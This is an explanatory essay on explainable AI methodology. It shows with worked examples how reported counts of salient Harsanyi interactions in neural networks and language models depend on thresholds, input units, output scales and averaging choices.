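# How salience thresholds and choice of input units affect reported counts of interactions in neural networks

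## What an interaction is and how interactions are counted

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of why a trained model produces its outputs. One of its methods divides a neural network's output on a single input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into contributions from groups of input parts. Researchers call each contribution an interaction. For instance, in a network that judges the tone of film reviews, "not" and "good" together may push the output in a direction that neither word would alone.

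A ten-word sentence contains 1,023 different groups of words, and any of them could contribute to a network's output. Several papers report that only a few dozen contribute noticeably. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, reported 10 to 100 for most of the networks they examined. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, found about 20 to 80 per input. The most recent figure, from Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, is 50 to 150 per prompt for large language models. If these numbers describe the networks themselves, then on any one input a system with billions of parameters would behave like a list of rules short enough for a person to read and check.

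Counting the interactions in a network, unlike counting its layers, requires a calculation. Whoever runs the calculation must first decide what the input parts are, what it means for a part to be absent, and how large a contribution must be to count.

### Masking and the output score

To calculate interactions, researchers first divide the input into n input units. A unit is a piece that is masked or kept as a whole, such as a word, a token (one of the word fragments that a language model reads), a patch of an image, or a column in a table. To mask a unit, researchers replace it with a fixed baseline value, which hides the original value from the network. Common baselines are zero, the unit's average value over the dataset, and, for images, a blurred copy. Ren and colleagues discuss all three and regard the best choice as an open problem. For language models, Lou and colleagues replace a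 word's embedding, the vector of numbers that represents it inside the model, with a baseline vector that stands for "no information".

Since each unit is either masked or not, an input with n units has 2^n versions. The researcher runs the network on all of them and records an output score v for each. In classification, this score is usually the log-odds of the correct class, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives to that class. A probability of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, and 90 percent has log-odds of about 2.2. For a language model, p is the probability of one particular next token. The score when the units in the set T are unmasked and all the others are masked is written v(T).

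The number of runs doubles with each added unit. Ten units require 1,024 runs, twenty require more than a million, and thirty require more than a billion. Studies that compute every effect therefore use few units. Ren and colleagues, for example, plot all effects for inputs with 8 to 12 units.

### The AND interaction, with a three-word example

An AND interaction is an effect that is present only when every unit in a set is unmasked. For a set S, its size is

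I(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T)

where |S| is the number of units in S, and the sum runs over every subset of S, including the empty set and S itself. The signs alternate with the size of the subset. For two units i and j the formula reduces to v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅), which is the part of the pair's joint effect that the two separate effects do not account for.

In an invented example, a network reads the phrase "not very good", and v is the log-odds that the review is positive. The three words, each treated as one unit, give eight masked versions of the phrase, and therefore eight scores and eight effects.

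| Unmasked words | Output score v | Effect I of this set | Size relative to the strongest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| not | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.17 |
| very | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| good | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| not, very | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.07 |
| not, good | −1.3 | −3.0 | 1.00 |
| very, good | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| not, very, good | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

Unmasking "good" alone raises the score from 0.2 to 2.2, so its effect is 2.0. Unmasking "not" alone lowers the score by 0.5. If these effects were additive, "not good" would score 0.2 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.7. It scores −1.3, which is 3.0 lower, so the interaction between the two words is −3.0. Calculating the interaction among all three words requires all eight scores: −0.7 + 0.4 + 1.3 − 2.9 − 0.3 + 0.3 + 2.2 − 0.2 = 0.1.

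The economist John Harsanyi introduced the formula in a 1963 paper on bargaining. He used it to define the "dividend" of a coalition, which is what a group of players earns together beyond what the smaller groups inside it already earn. Here the players are the input units and the payoff is the output score. Mathematicians call the same operation the Möbius transform. Splitting each dividend equally among the coalition's members gives the Shapley value, a more familiar measure that assigns one number to each player. In the example, "good" receives 0.83 and "not" receives −2.07, but these numbers don't show the strong interaction between the two words that contributes to both.

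Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has applied the dividend to neural networks since 2021. Ren, Li and colleagues set out the approach in a paper published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023. All three counts quoted at the start come from this group.

### Why exact reconstruction is no evidence of sparsity

Harsanyi's effects have a convenient property. For any set S of unmasked units, the effects of all the subsets of S add up to the score:

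v(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of I(T)

For "very good" in the table, the effects add up to the expected total (0.2 + 0.1 + 2.0 + 0.6 = 2.9), and the sums for the other seven rows are also correct. Ren and colleagues present this as a theorem about faithfulness, saying that a graph built from the effects "faithfully encodes the inference logic of the DNN" (deep neural network).

But their proof uses no property of the network. When each effect on the right-hand side is expanded into a sum of scores, the score of any smaller set L inside S appears once for every set that lies between L and S, half the time with a plus sign and half the time with a minus sign. These terms cancel, leaving only v(S). The identity would therefore hold for any eight numbers used as scores, and the eight effects contain the same information as the eight scores. Ren and colleagues also prove that no other set of effects satisfies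 the identity on every masked input. This result determines which effects to compute from the scores, but not how many of them will be small.

A function with no sparsity illustrates the difference. Its score is 1 when an odd number of its three units are unmasked, and 0 otherwise. Each single unit then has an effect of 1, each pair an effect of −2, and the triple an effect of 4. None of these seven effects is negligible, and their sum, 3 − 6 + 4 = 1, equals the score for the full input.

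The same caution applies to a comparison Ren and colleagues use to support their method. On a five-layer network trained to detect commercials in television news, they report a mean squared error of 9.4 × 10⁻¹² for the full set of Harsanyi effects and 125.5 for Shapley values. The first figure is rounding error, since the identity guarantees zero. The Harsanyi effects also use 2^n numbers to fit 2^n scores, whereas Shapley values supply only n. Li and Zhang warned that the effect might be "just a mathematical transformation" that makes the parts add up, and they looked for other kinds of evidence.

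A separate empirical claim, which could be false, is that a small set of effects, far fewer than 2^n, closely approximates the network's score on all the masked inputs. To find such a set, Ren and colleagues remove weak effects one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal worsens the fit least. They describe the result with a ratio R, which is the sum of the absolute values of the kept effects, divided by that same sum plus the absolute value of the part of the full input's score that the kept effects leave unexplained. R is 99.12 percent for one of their examples, a grammar judgment, and 95.80 percent for another, a sentiment judgment.

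R can understate the discarded effects because positive and negative ones offset each other in the remainder. Suppose one keeps only {good} and {not, good} in the three-word example. Their absolute sizes add up to 5.0 and their signed sum is −1.0. The full score is −0.7, so the remainder is 0.3, and R = 5.0 / 5.3, or 94 percent. The six discarded effects have a combined absolute size of 1.7, so dividing by the sum of all absolute effects would give 75 percent. R also measures the fit only on the full input. On "very good", the two kept effects predict 2.0, while the network gives 2.9.

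Tests on functions whose structure is known in advance support the method better. One such function is y = x₁x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆, where each variable is 0 or 1, so every product is an AND relation. Ren and colleagues took the strongest effects and measured their overlap with the true terms on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 1.00 for such functions, and 0.97 and 0.98 for two kinds of network trained to imitate similar ones. So when an output is a sum of a few AND terms, the largest effects match those terms. But the researchers already knew how many true terms there were and took exactly that many effects. For an ordinary network nobody knows this number, so researchers have to choose the cutoff some other way.

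### From effects to a count

That something is usually a salience threshold, the strength above which an effect counts; an interaction that exceeds it is salient. The threshold can be absolute, meaning a fixed amount in the units of the output score, or relative, meaning a share of the strongest effect on the same input. Relative thresholds work with the normalized strength, |I(S)| divided by the largest |I| on that input, which is the last column of the table. For a relative threshold τ, the count is

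K(τ) = the number of sets S with |I(S)| > τ · max |I|

K falls or stays the same as τ rises. With the same network and the same eight scores, the phrase "not very good" has seven interactions at a threshold of 2 percent, five at 5 percent (the level Li and Zhang use for their count of 20 to 80), four at 10 percent and two at 50 percent, excluding the empty set.

Relative and absolute thresholds also respond differently when the scores change. If every score in the example doubles, the relative count at 5 percent stays at five, while the count above an absolute threshold of 0.3 rises from four to five. If instead only the effect of {not, good} becomes ten times as strong, the 5 percent threshold rises from 0.15 to 1.5, and the relative count drops from five to two even though the other effects are unchanged. The absolute count stays at four.

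Papers often break counts down by order, which *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) defines as the number of units in the set. The lowest order is one, so a single word acting alone counts as an interaction, unlike in ordinary usage. In the example, two of the five interactions that are salient at 5 percent are of this kind, {not} and {good}. If a network only added up a fixed amount for each word, its words would not interact in the ordinary sense. It would still count as very sparse, because it would have at most n nonzero effects besides the empty set's, all of order one.

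The count also depends on whether it includes the empty set. Under the formula, the empty set's effect is the score of the fully masked input. Ren, Li and colleagues include the empty set among the 2^n candidates. Ren, Gao and colleagues first subtract the fully masked score from every score, which makes the empty set's effect zero. In the example, including the empty set would raise the count at the 5 percent threshold from five to six.

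### What has to be fixed before counting

Two people who examine the same network on the same input can thus count different numbers of interactions without either making a mistake. To get the same count, they have to agree on a fairly long list of settings.

Some of these choices concern the input. Researchers must decide which parts of the input to treat as units and what the units are, which according to Lou and colleagues may be tokens, words or phrases. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) study multiple-choice questions, treating the words of the question and answer options as units and never masking the surrounding template. Researchers must also choose the baseline value, which determines what the network receives in place of a masked unit.

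Which interactions are counted also depends on the output score. Log-odds are the usual choice, but the formula accepts any number. Converting the eight log-odds in the table to probabilities and applying the same formula still gives five interactions above 5 percent, but {not, very, good} replaces {very, good}.

Researchers also choose which types of interaction to count. Many studies add OR interactions, effects that are present when at least one unit in the set is unmasked, which doubles the number of candidates from 2^n to 2^(n+1). Other transforms, such as the Fourier transform, would divide the same scores differently. Some researchers also adjust the scores before computing interactions. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) describes a procedure that learns how to split each score between AND and OR effects so that few effects are large. The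 procedure also removes small noise from the scores, because such noise can strongly alter the effects of large sets.

Finally, the count depends on the threshold, whether it is relative or absolute, whether single units and the empty set are included, and whether interactions are counted input by input or read off a curve averaged over many inputs. The scale can also vary. Qin and colleagues subtract the smallest absolute effect before dividing by the range between the smallest and largest, and they use a threshold of 0.1. The smallest effect is usually close to zero when there are thousands of candidates, so the subtraction changes little, but in the example with seven sets it lowers {not, very} from 0.07 to 0.03 and reduces the count at 5 percent from five to four.

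## The 5 percent threshold in the study that reported 20 to 80 interactions

The count of 20 to 80 interactions per input comes from a study that Li and Zhang presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023. They tested whether Harsanyi effects reflect something a network has learned. They reasoned that if so, a few strong effects should account for the output on each input, and the same interactions should appear on similar inputs and in other networks trained for the same task. Each interaction should also push the output in a consistent direction. These tests all need a cutoff between strong and weak effects, which Li and Zhang set at 5 percent of the strongest effect.

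### The networks and the count

The study covers six datasets. Two are tables, one of final tic-tac-toe boards and one of wifi signal strengths used to locate a phone in a building. Three are image sets in which the networks had to tell the digit 3 from other digits, faces with eyeglasses from faces without, and birds from background. The sixth contains three-dimensional point clouds of objects such as motorbikes. Li and Zhang trained five-layer networks on the tables and standard architectures such as AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and PointNet on the rest. Accuracy ranged from 95.67 to 100 percent, so the count describes fairly small networks that were almost perfectly accurate on easy tasks.

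On the images and point clouds, Li and Zhang used 8 to 10 units per input, each a part that people had marked, such as the left eye or the front wheel. A side test with automatically drawn image regions also produced few strong effects. For every input, they computed the interaction effects from the log-odds of the correct class and sorted their normalized strengths from strongest to weakest. They then averaged these sorted lists over inputs to get one curve per network, and most of each curve lay close to zero. Using the 5 percent threshold on these curves, they concluded that an input has "only about 20-80" salient interactions. They give no reason for choosing 5 percent rather than, say, 3 or 8 percent.

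Eight units allow 256 sets and ten allow 1,024. The paper gives one range for all its tasks without matching counts to numbers of units, so the reported interactions could be anywhere from 2 percent of the possible sets (20 of 1,024) to 31 percent (80 of 256). With nine units, as on a tic-tac-toe board, the range would be 4 to 16 percent of 512 sets. Li and Zhang also extracted OR interactions, and if the count includes them, the number of candidates doubles and these percentages fall by half.

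A control experiment in the same paper suggests that the true share is often near the low end. Li and Zhang replaced each of two networks' salient interactions with the same number of sets drawn at random from all 2^n, then measured what fraction of the first random collection also appeared in the second. On average, this fraction equals the second network's number of salient interactions divided by 2^n. It was usually below 0.05, which implies fewer than 26 salient interactions with nine units and fewer than 52 with ten.

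### What happened when Li and Zhang moved the threshold

Two of their experiments use more than one threshold, though neither comes with a new count per input.

To test whether interactions recur across inputs, Li and Zhang listed the ones that were most often salient within a category, such as motorbikes. They called the list a dictionary and measured what share of an average input's salient interactions it contained. For this test they raised the threshold to 10 percent to study "highly salient" interactions, and found that 30 to 100 entries usually covered more than 60 to 80 percent of them. In an appendix they repeated the experiment at 5 percent, where the same coverage took 40 to 150 entries. Inputs share interactions at either threshold, but the lower one requires a dictionary a third to a half larger.

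With nine units, a dictionary of 150 entries contains 29 percent of all 512 possible sets, so it would cover roughly that share of interactions scattered at random. The reported coverage is well above this. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026), a later study from the same group, fixed the dictionary at 100 entries and again used nine parts per input. The dictionary covered 83.0 percent of the salient interactions in 50 faces with eyeglasses and 68.7 percent of those in 100 motorbikes.

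The threshold matters more in comparisons between networks. Li and Zhang trained pairs of networks to recognize the digit 3 and measured what fraction of the first network's salient interactions were also salient in the second. They raised the first network's threshold in steps and kept the second's at 5 percent. They repeated the test with adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it.

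| Threshold for the first network | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, normal training | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| VGG-13, adversarial training | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16, normal training | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| VGG-16, adversarial training | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

For the normally trained VGG-13 pair, the overlap rises from 0.61 to 0.95. Li and Zhang read this as a sign that different networks learn the stronger interactions more reliably. That may be true, but some of the rise is due to the 5 percent threshold. An interaction with a relative strength of 6 percent in the first network drops out of the overlap if it is at 4 percent in the second, whereas one at 30 percent would have to fall below 5 percent. The overlap would therefore increase even if strong and weak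 interactions varied equally between networks.

The comparison between training methods also changes with the threshold. Li and Zhang conclude that adversarially trained networks usually share more interactions than normally trained ones. This holds at 5 percent, where the differences are 0.05 and 0.06. At 15 percent the two VGG-13 pairs share equally, and at 25 percent the normally trained VGG-16 pair shares slightly more.

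Qin and colleagues cite Li and Zhang's experiments as showing that conclusions are not sensitive to the threshold. That is fair for the broad conclusion that inputs and networks share interactions, but it doesn't apply to the number of interactions.

### How the shape of the curve determines the count

Let s(r) be the normalized strength of the r-th strongest interaction, so that s(1) = 1. The count at a threshold τ is the largest r for which s(r) is above τ. On a plot, this is where the falling curve crosses a horizontal line at height τ. Changing τ changes the count by an amount that depends on how steep the curve is at the crossing.

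Suppose each interaction is a tenth weaker than the one before it, so that s(r) = 0.9^(r−1). Then s(r) exceeds τ as long as

r − 1 < ln(1/τ) / ln(1/0.9)

For τ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 28.4, which gives 29 interactions. Halving the threshold always adds six or seven more. If strength is instead 1/rank, the count is about 1/τ, so halving the threshold roughly doubles the count.

| How strength falls with rank | Count at 10% | Count at 5% | Count at 1% |
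|---|---|---|---|
| By a tenth at each rank | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| As 1/rank | about 10 | about 20 | about 100 |
| As 1/rank² | 3 | 4 | about 10 |
| 25 effects above 20%, all others below 0.5% | 25 | 25 | 25 |

At 5 percent the first two curves give similar counts, both within or near Li and Zhang's range, so someone who knows only the count at that threshold can't tell the networks apart. Which network has more salient interactions also depends on the threshold. The 1/rank network has fewer than the other at 5 percent, but at 1 percent it has about 100 and the other has 44.

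Only the count in the last row stays the same across the thresholds. Its curve has a gap, a range of strengths in which there are no interactions, so every threshold inside the gap gives the same count. Without a gap, a count is still fairly robust if the curve drops steeply near the threshold. A count can also be robust when the network isn't sparse. For example, if strength fell in a straight line from 1 to 0 over 1,000 ranks, the three thresholds would give similar counts of about 900, 950 and 990 interactions.

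The sum of the absolute effects limits how many can exceed the threshold. If they add up to A times the strongest effect, at most A/τ of them can exceed a threshold of τ times the strongest, because any more would push the sum above its total. The theoretical upper bound in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) is also proportional to 1/τ, so halving the threshold doubles the bound.

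Li and Zhang's dictionaries grew by a third to a half when the threshold went from 10 to 5 percent. Over the same step, the count of interactions grows by about a third if each interaction is a tenth weaker than the last, and doubles if strength is 1/rank. This hints that interaction strength in their networks falls faster than 1/rank in that region. The evidence is weak because a dictionary pools many inputs, so its size is not a count per input.

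Qin and colleagues defend their 10 percent threshold by describing a sharp "elbow" in the curve, which separates a small group of strong interactions from a long tail near zero. They argue that any threshold from 5 to 15 percent captures the strong group. A gap between the two groups would settle the question, but a curve can appear to have an elbow without a gap. With 2,048 candidates, the 1/rank curve falls from 1 to 0.05 within the first 1 percent of the horizontal axis and then runs nearly flat, so it looks like the letter L on an ordinary plot, even though it is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

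Qin and colleagues' robustness test shows that there is no gap in interaction strengths between 5 and 20 percent. They computed a prompt-sensitivity score, which measures how much a model's salient interactions change when the formatting of a prompt changes, for 50 language models at 16 thresholds in that range. The scores vary with the threshold, but they would be identical if no interactions had strengths in the range, because every threshold would then select the same interactions. The score of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct falls at each reported step, from 1.328 at 5 percent to 1.222 at 20 percent, while that of Llama-2-13B rises from 1.592 to 1.655. The ranking of the models barely changes, with an average rank correlation of 0.99 between thresholds, so the choice of threshold matters little for comparing models, which is Qin and colleagues' purpose. They don't report how many interactions each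 threshold selects.

This problem came up earlier in signal processing. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) examined fifteen ways to measure how concentrated a list of numbers is. One of them counts the numbers that exceed a threshold. They wrote that the choice of threshold is "crucial" to whether the result is meaningful, and called this undesirable. Only the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, met all six of their criteria. It needs no threshold, and it ranges from 0 when all values are equal to nearly 1 when a single value dominates a long list.

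For 1,024 effects, the Gini index is 0.98 if each effect is 10 percent weaker than the one before and 0.73 if strength is 1/rank. By this measure the first curve is much sparser, even though it has more salient interactions at the 5 percent threshold. Adding zeros to a list raises the index. Hurley and Rickard consider this desirable, but it is a drawback here because adding an input unit that the network ignores doubles the number of candidate sets, and every new effect is zero. The network would then look sparser even though its behavior had not changed.

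### Dividing by the strongest effect

The threshold differs from input to input because it is a share of the strongest effect. Li and Zhang list the leading effects for two sentences that a small network classified by tone. In "It's just not very smart", the strongest effect is −2.56, for {not, very}, so the 5 percent threshold is 0.13. In "It is not too fast and not too slow", the strongest is 6.49, for the first "not too", so the threshold is 0.32. An effect of 0.2 would count as salient in the first sentence and as noise in the second, although it changes the log-odds by the same amount in both. Even an effect of 0.3, enough to move a probability from 50 to 57 percent, would not count as salient in the second sentence.

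A single dominant interaction can thus shorten the list even if the others don't change, as the "not very good" example showed. This is arguably correct for a measure of sparsity, since Hurley and Rickard's "Bill Gates" criterion requires sparsity to increase as one value grows far beyond the rest. This effect is less satisfactory if the aim is to count the interactions that make a practical difference to the output.

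The strongest interaction always has a normalized strength of 1, so unless every effect is zero, any network has at least one salient interaction under this rule, even if it has learned nothing useful. For example, Li and Zhang trained networks on the wifi task with random labels on part of the training data, then applied the same tests. The networks still had salient interactions, but with heavy label noise a dictionary covered far fewer of them.

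Li and Zhang read their counts off curves averaged over many inputs, and the count on an averaged curve can differ a good deal from the average count. Suppose 90 percent of inputs have 10 interactions of strength 1, the other 10 percent have 100 such interactions, and all other effects are 0. The average count is 19. On the averaged curve, ranks 11 to 100 have a height of 0.10, because a tenth of the inputs contribute a strength of 1 there and the rest contribute 0. These ranks are all above the 5 percent threshold, so the curve gives a count of 100.

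The averaged curve can also give too low a count. Suppose 90 percent of inputs have 40 salient interactions, 10 of them strong and 30 with a strength of 5.5 percent, and the remaining inputs have only the 10 strong ones. At ranks 11 to 40, the averaged curve has a height of 4.95 percent, just below the threshold, so it gives a count of 10, while the average count per input is 37.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the number of salient interactions averaged over inputs. Their averages run from 10.2 to 79.1 depending on the model. The image classifiers and language models have ten input units, and the point-cloud network has nine. The top of this range is close to the top of Li and Zhang's, and the bottom is about half of theirs. An average still gives little information about individual inputs, because a network with 40 salient interactions on every input would have the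 same average as one that alternates between 5 and 75.

### What the discarded effects can add up to

A threshold limits the size of each discarded effect but not their sum. For example, an input with ten units and 30 salient interactions has 994 effects below the threshold. If all of them were just under 5 percent of the strongest effect and had the same sign, they would add up to almost 994 × 0.05 = 49.7 times the strongest effect. The 30 salient interactions could add up to at most 30 times the strongest effect, so the effects discarded as noise would have the larger total.

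A trained network is unlikely to behave this way, because its output would have to rise sharply as the last few units were unmasked. Such a function does exist, since any list of effects corresponds to a possible set of scores. If the signs were random, most of the effects would cancel, but their sum would typically still be around √994 × 0.05, or 1.6 times the strongest interaction.

The potential error also grows with the number of unmasked units, so it is greatest on the full input, the one researchers set out to explain. With five of the ten units unmasked, only 32 sets contribute to the score, so the discarded effects can add up to at most 1.6 times the strongest effect. If their signs are random, the total is typically less than 0.3 times the strongest effect.

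Real curves fall with rank, so most of the discarded effects will be much weaker than 5 percent of the strongest. How much weaker again depends on the curve's shape. If each of 1,024 effects is a tenth weaker than the one before, those below 5 percent have a combined absolute size of 0.47 times the strongest effect, or about 5 percent of the total. If strength is 1/rank, their combined size is about 3.9 times the strongest effect, or more than half of the total. The first network has 29 salient interactions and the second has about 20, so a reader could not tell from the counts alone how much was discarded.

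So a count needs a separate check of how well the listed interactions reproduce the output. Li and Zhang write that the score is approximately the sum of the salient effects, but they support this with the sorted curves and report no measured error for the interactions above 5 percent. Ren and colleagues measured the fit with the ratio R described earlier, for lists they had chosen for that purpose. Zhang and colleagues used the 100 strongest interactions to predict the output on all masked versions of an input, and the predictions explained 99.7 percent of the variance in the network's output (R² = 0.997).

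This is good evidence that short lists can work, but not for the particular count, because 100 is more than the 10.2 to 79.1 interactions that Zhang and colleagues call salient. Qin and colleagues' study has the same mismatch. They show a close match using the strongest 3 or 5 percent of all interactions, which for ten units would be 61 or 102 out of 2,048, and then define salience by a strength of 10 percent. Choosing a fixed number of interactions gives the same list as setting a minimum strength only by chance.

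### Log-odds and probabilities

Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change a relative count, so the count is the same whether the log-odds use natural or base-2 logarithms. Adding a constant to every score changes only the effect of the empty set.

The conversion from log-odds to probabilities, however, is nonlinear. The same change in log-odds changes the probability a lot near 50 percent and very little near 0 or 100 percent. Two invented networks, each with two input units, a and b, illustrate the effect.

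| | Neither unmasked | Only a | Only b | Both | Interaction of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1, log-odds | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Network 1, probability | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |
| Network 2, log-odds | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 2.20 | 0.50 |
| Network 2, probability | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0 |

In network 1 the two units don't interact on the log-odds scale, because each adds 2 and together they add 4. On the probability scale the second unit has less room to raise the score, so an interaction of −0.28 appears, 73 percent as strong as the effect of unit a alone. Network 2 has an interaction on the log-odds scale that is 59 percent as strong as a single unit's effect, and it disappears on the probability scale. With the 5 percent rule, each network has two salient interactions on one scale and three on the other, although the network itself is unchanged.

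The choice of output score matters most for confident networks, and Li and Zhang's networks were nearly perfect at their tasks. Raising a probability from 0.9999 to 0.999999 adds 4.6 to the log-odds but almost nothing to the probability. An interaction responsible for that increase could be among the strongest measured in log-odds and still be negligible measured in probability. Li and Zhang mention that other researchers have used the probability or the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of prediction error, but they chose log-odds because earlier work had used it.

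Statisticians have long known that whether two variables interact can depend on the scale of the outcome. In a simulation in *Linear Model and Extensions*, a 2024 textbook, the outcome is the exponential of two variables plus noise. Regression finds a significant interaction between the variables when fitted to the outcome itself, but none when fitted to its logarithm. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) gives separate definitions of "no interaction" for differences in risk, log-risk and log-odds.

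*Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome scale makes the effects additive. Some interactions are not removable. For example, if a treatment helps men on average and harms women, no change of scale will make its effect the same for both. The same test can be applied to the phrase "not very good". Unmasking "good" raises the log-odds from 0.2 to 2.2 when "not" is masked, but lowers them from −0.3 to −1.3 when "not" is visible. Because the direction reverses, {not, good} is an interaction on every scale that preserves the order of the scores. "Very" raises the score by 0.7 when "good" is visible and by 0.1 when it is masked, and {very, good} is the interaction that falls below 5 percent when probabilities replace log-odds.

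## Ten words per sentence: interaction counts in language models

Li and Zhang's main tests used at most ten units per input. Language models read much longer inputs, which have far too many masked versions to run them all. Ren, Gao and colleagues (ICLR 2024) masked only ten words of each passage and left the rest visible. They found averages of about 29 to 51 salient interactions per sentence, and offered a theorem to explain why such counts stay small.

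### Choosing the sentences and the words

The experiment covered three openly available models: OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B from Meta, and Aquila-7B from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The number in each name is the approximate number of parameters in billions. The text came from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset built on Wikipedia passages. To limit computation, the researchers used only the first 1,000 of more than 20,000 sentences.

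Each prompt contains at least the first 30 words of a passage. The target, which the model has to predict, is the first word after those 30 that is not a stop word (a common function word such as "the" or "a") and has no punctuation, such as periods or semicolons, in the five positions before it. The prompt is everything before the target.

In each prompt, ten meaningful words served as the units, and the remaining 20 or more words stayed visible in every run. The annotation of the ten words comes from *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled into Symbolic Concepts?* by Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), an earlier study of OPT-1.3B from the same group. That study fixed the number of interactions in advance, at 50, 100, 150 or 200, and checked how closely each list reproduced the model's scores. Ren, Gao and colleagues instead counted the interactions above a threshold.

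One filter then removed sentences for which the model predicted a stop word. Another removed sentences for which the log-odds of the next word were not sufficiently higher with all ten words visible than with all ten masked. The minimum difference was 1 for OPT-1.3B, 2 for LLaMA-7B and 3 for Aquila-7B, so the odds had to rise by a factor of at least 2.7, 7.4 and 20 respectively.

This second filter measures how much the ten words add to the prediction, although Ren, Gao and colleagues describe it as a way to discard low-confidence predictions. If the background words alone make the next word 99 percent likely and the ten chosen words raise this to 99.5 percent, the log-odds rise by only 0.7. The sentence then fails the filter for all three models, even though the model is nearly certain of the next word. The counts therefore describe sentences in which the chosen words matter a good deal.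 Since the cutoffs differ between models, the three averages may not cover the same sentences, and the paper doesn't report how many sentences passed.

### The counts and their spread

The threshold was again 5 percent of the strongest effect on the same sentence. The researchers counted only AND interactions, after allowing for small noise in the scores. The table gives averages with standard deviations.

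| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reported count | 28.73 ± 52.37 | 50.53 ± 40.37 | 30.13 ± 26.20 |
| Share of sentences whose average score rises steadily | 89.87% | 84.52% | 87.46% |
| Count on those sentences | 29.06 ± 52.46 | 50.71 ± 40.35 | 30.16 ± 26.22 |
| Count on the other sentences | 42.67 ± 38.87 | 79.71 ± 59.43 | 65.94 ± 69.99 |

The main counts amount to 3 to 5 percent of the 1,024 possible sets. For OPT-1.3B, however, the standard deviation (52.37) is almost twice the mean (28.73). Since counts can't be negative, the distribution must be skewed, with a few sentences having very many interactions. The largest of a set of non-negative numbers is at least the mean plus the squared standard deviation divided by the mean. Here that is 28.73 + 52.37² / 28.73, or about 124, so at least one sentence has more than four times the average number of interactions.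 For example, if 90 percent of the sentences had 12 interactions and 10 percent had 180, the mean would be 28.8 and the standard deviation 50.4, close to the reported values, but no sentence would have about 29 interactions.

The interaction counts for the six example sentences in Ren, Gao and colleagues' appendix are consistent with a skewed distribution. OPT-1.3B has 8 and 15 interactions on its two examples, LLaMA-7B has 20 and 22, and Aquila-7B has 15 and 46. Five of the six counts are below the average for their model. The exception is Aquila-7B's 46, for a prompt that begins "Super Bowl 50 was an American football game" and leads the model to predict "defeated".

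The lower rows of the table separate the sentences by how the score changes as words become visible. The researchers averaged the score over all sets of one visible word, then over all sets of two, and so on up to ten. For most sentences this average never falls, but for 10 to 15 percent it falls at least once. Those sentences have about one and a half to two times as many salient interactions. Ren, Gao and colleagues still call these interactions very sparse, since even 80 are only 8 percent of the possible sets. They suspect that the models have not been trained enough on such varied text.

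Ordinary negation can produce the same pattern. In the "not very good" example, the average log-odds of a positive review are 0.2 with no words visible, 0.73 with one, 0.40 with two and −0.7 with all three. The log-odds of a negative review have the opposite signs, so their average falls before it rises. The phrase fails the test either way, though nothing about it suggests poor training.

The main counts seem to cover only the sentences with a steady rise, the ones to which the theorem applies. For every model, the main count is lower than the average of either group of sentences, which is impossible for an average over both. Part of the gap arises because the main count covers only sets of up to nine words and so omits the set of all ten, but this can lower the count by at most one per sentence. Weighting the two groups by their shares gives averages of 30.4, 55.2 and 34.6, each more than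 one above the main count. Including the other sentences would raise the average by 6 percent for OPT-1.3B, 9 percent for LLaMA-7B and 15 percent for Aquila-7B.

### What happens when the other words stay visible

A count based on ten chosen words describes how those words interact given the rest of the prompt. Suppose a model's score for predicting "stop" is 4 when the words "red", "traffic" and "light" are all visible in the prompt, and 0 otherwise. The interaction researchers find depends on which of the three words they treat as units.

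| Units | Always visible | Interaction found |
|---|---|---|
| red, traffic, light | none | {red, traffic, light}, order 3, effect 4 |
| red, light | traffic | {red, light}, order 2, effect 4 |
| light | red, traffic | {light}, order 1, effect 4 |
| other words only | red, traffic, light | none |

In the second row, a third-order interaction becomes a second-order one because "traffic" no longer varies. In the last row, the effect is part of the score that remains when all units are masked. Ren, Gao and colleagues subtract that score before they compute anything, so the interaction is not counted.

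The general rule follows from a lemma in their appendix. If B is the set of words that always stay visible, the measured effect of a set S is

I(S, with B visible) = Σ over L ⊆ B of I(S ∪ L)

where the effects on the right are those one would find if every word were a unit. Each measured effect therefore adds up the effects of S alone and of S together with every possible group of background words. With 20 background words there are 1,048,576 terms in each sum.

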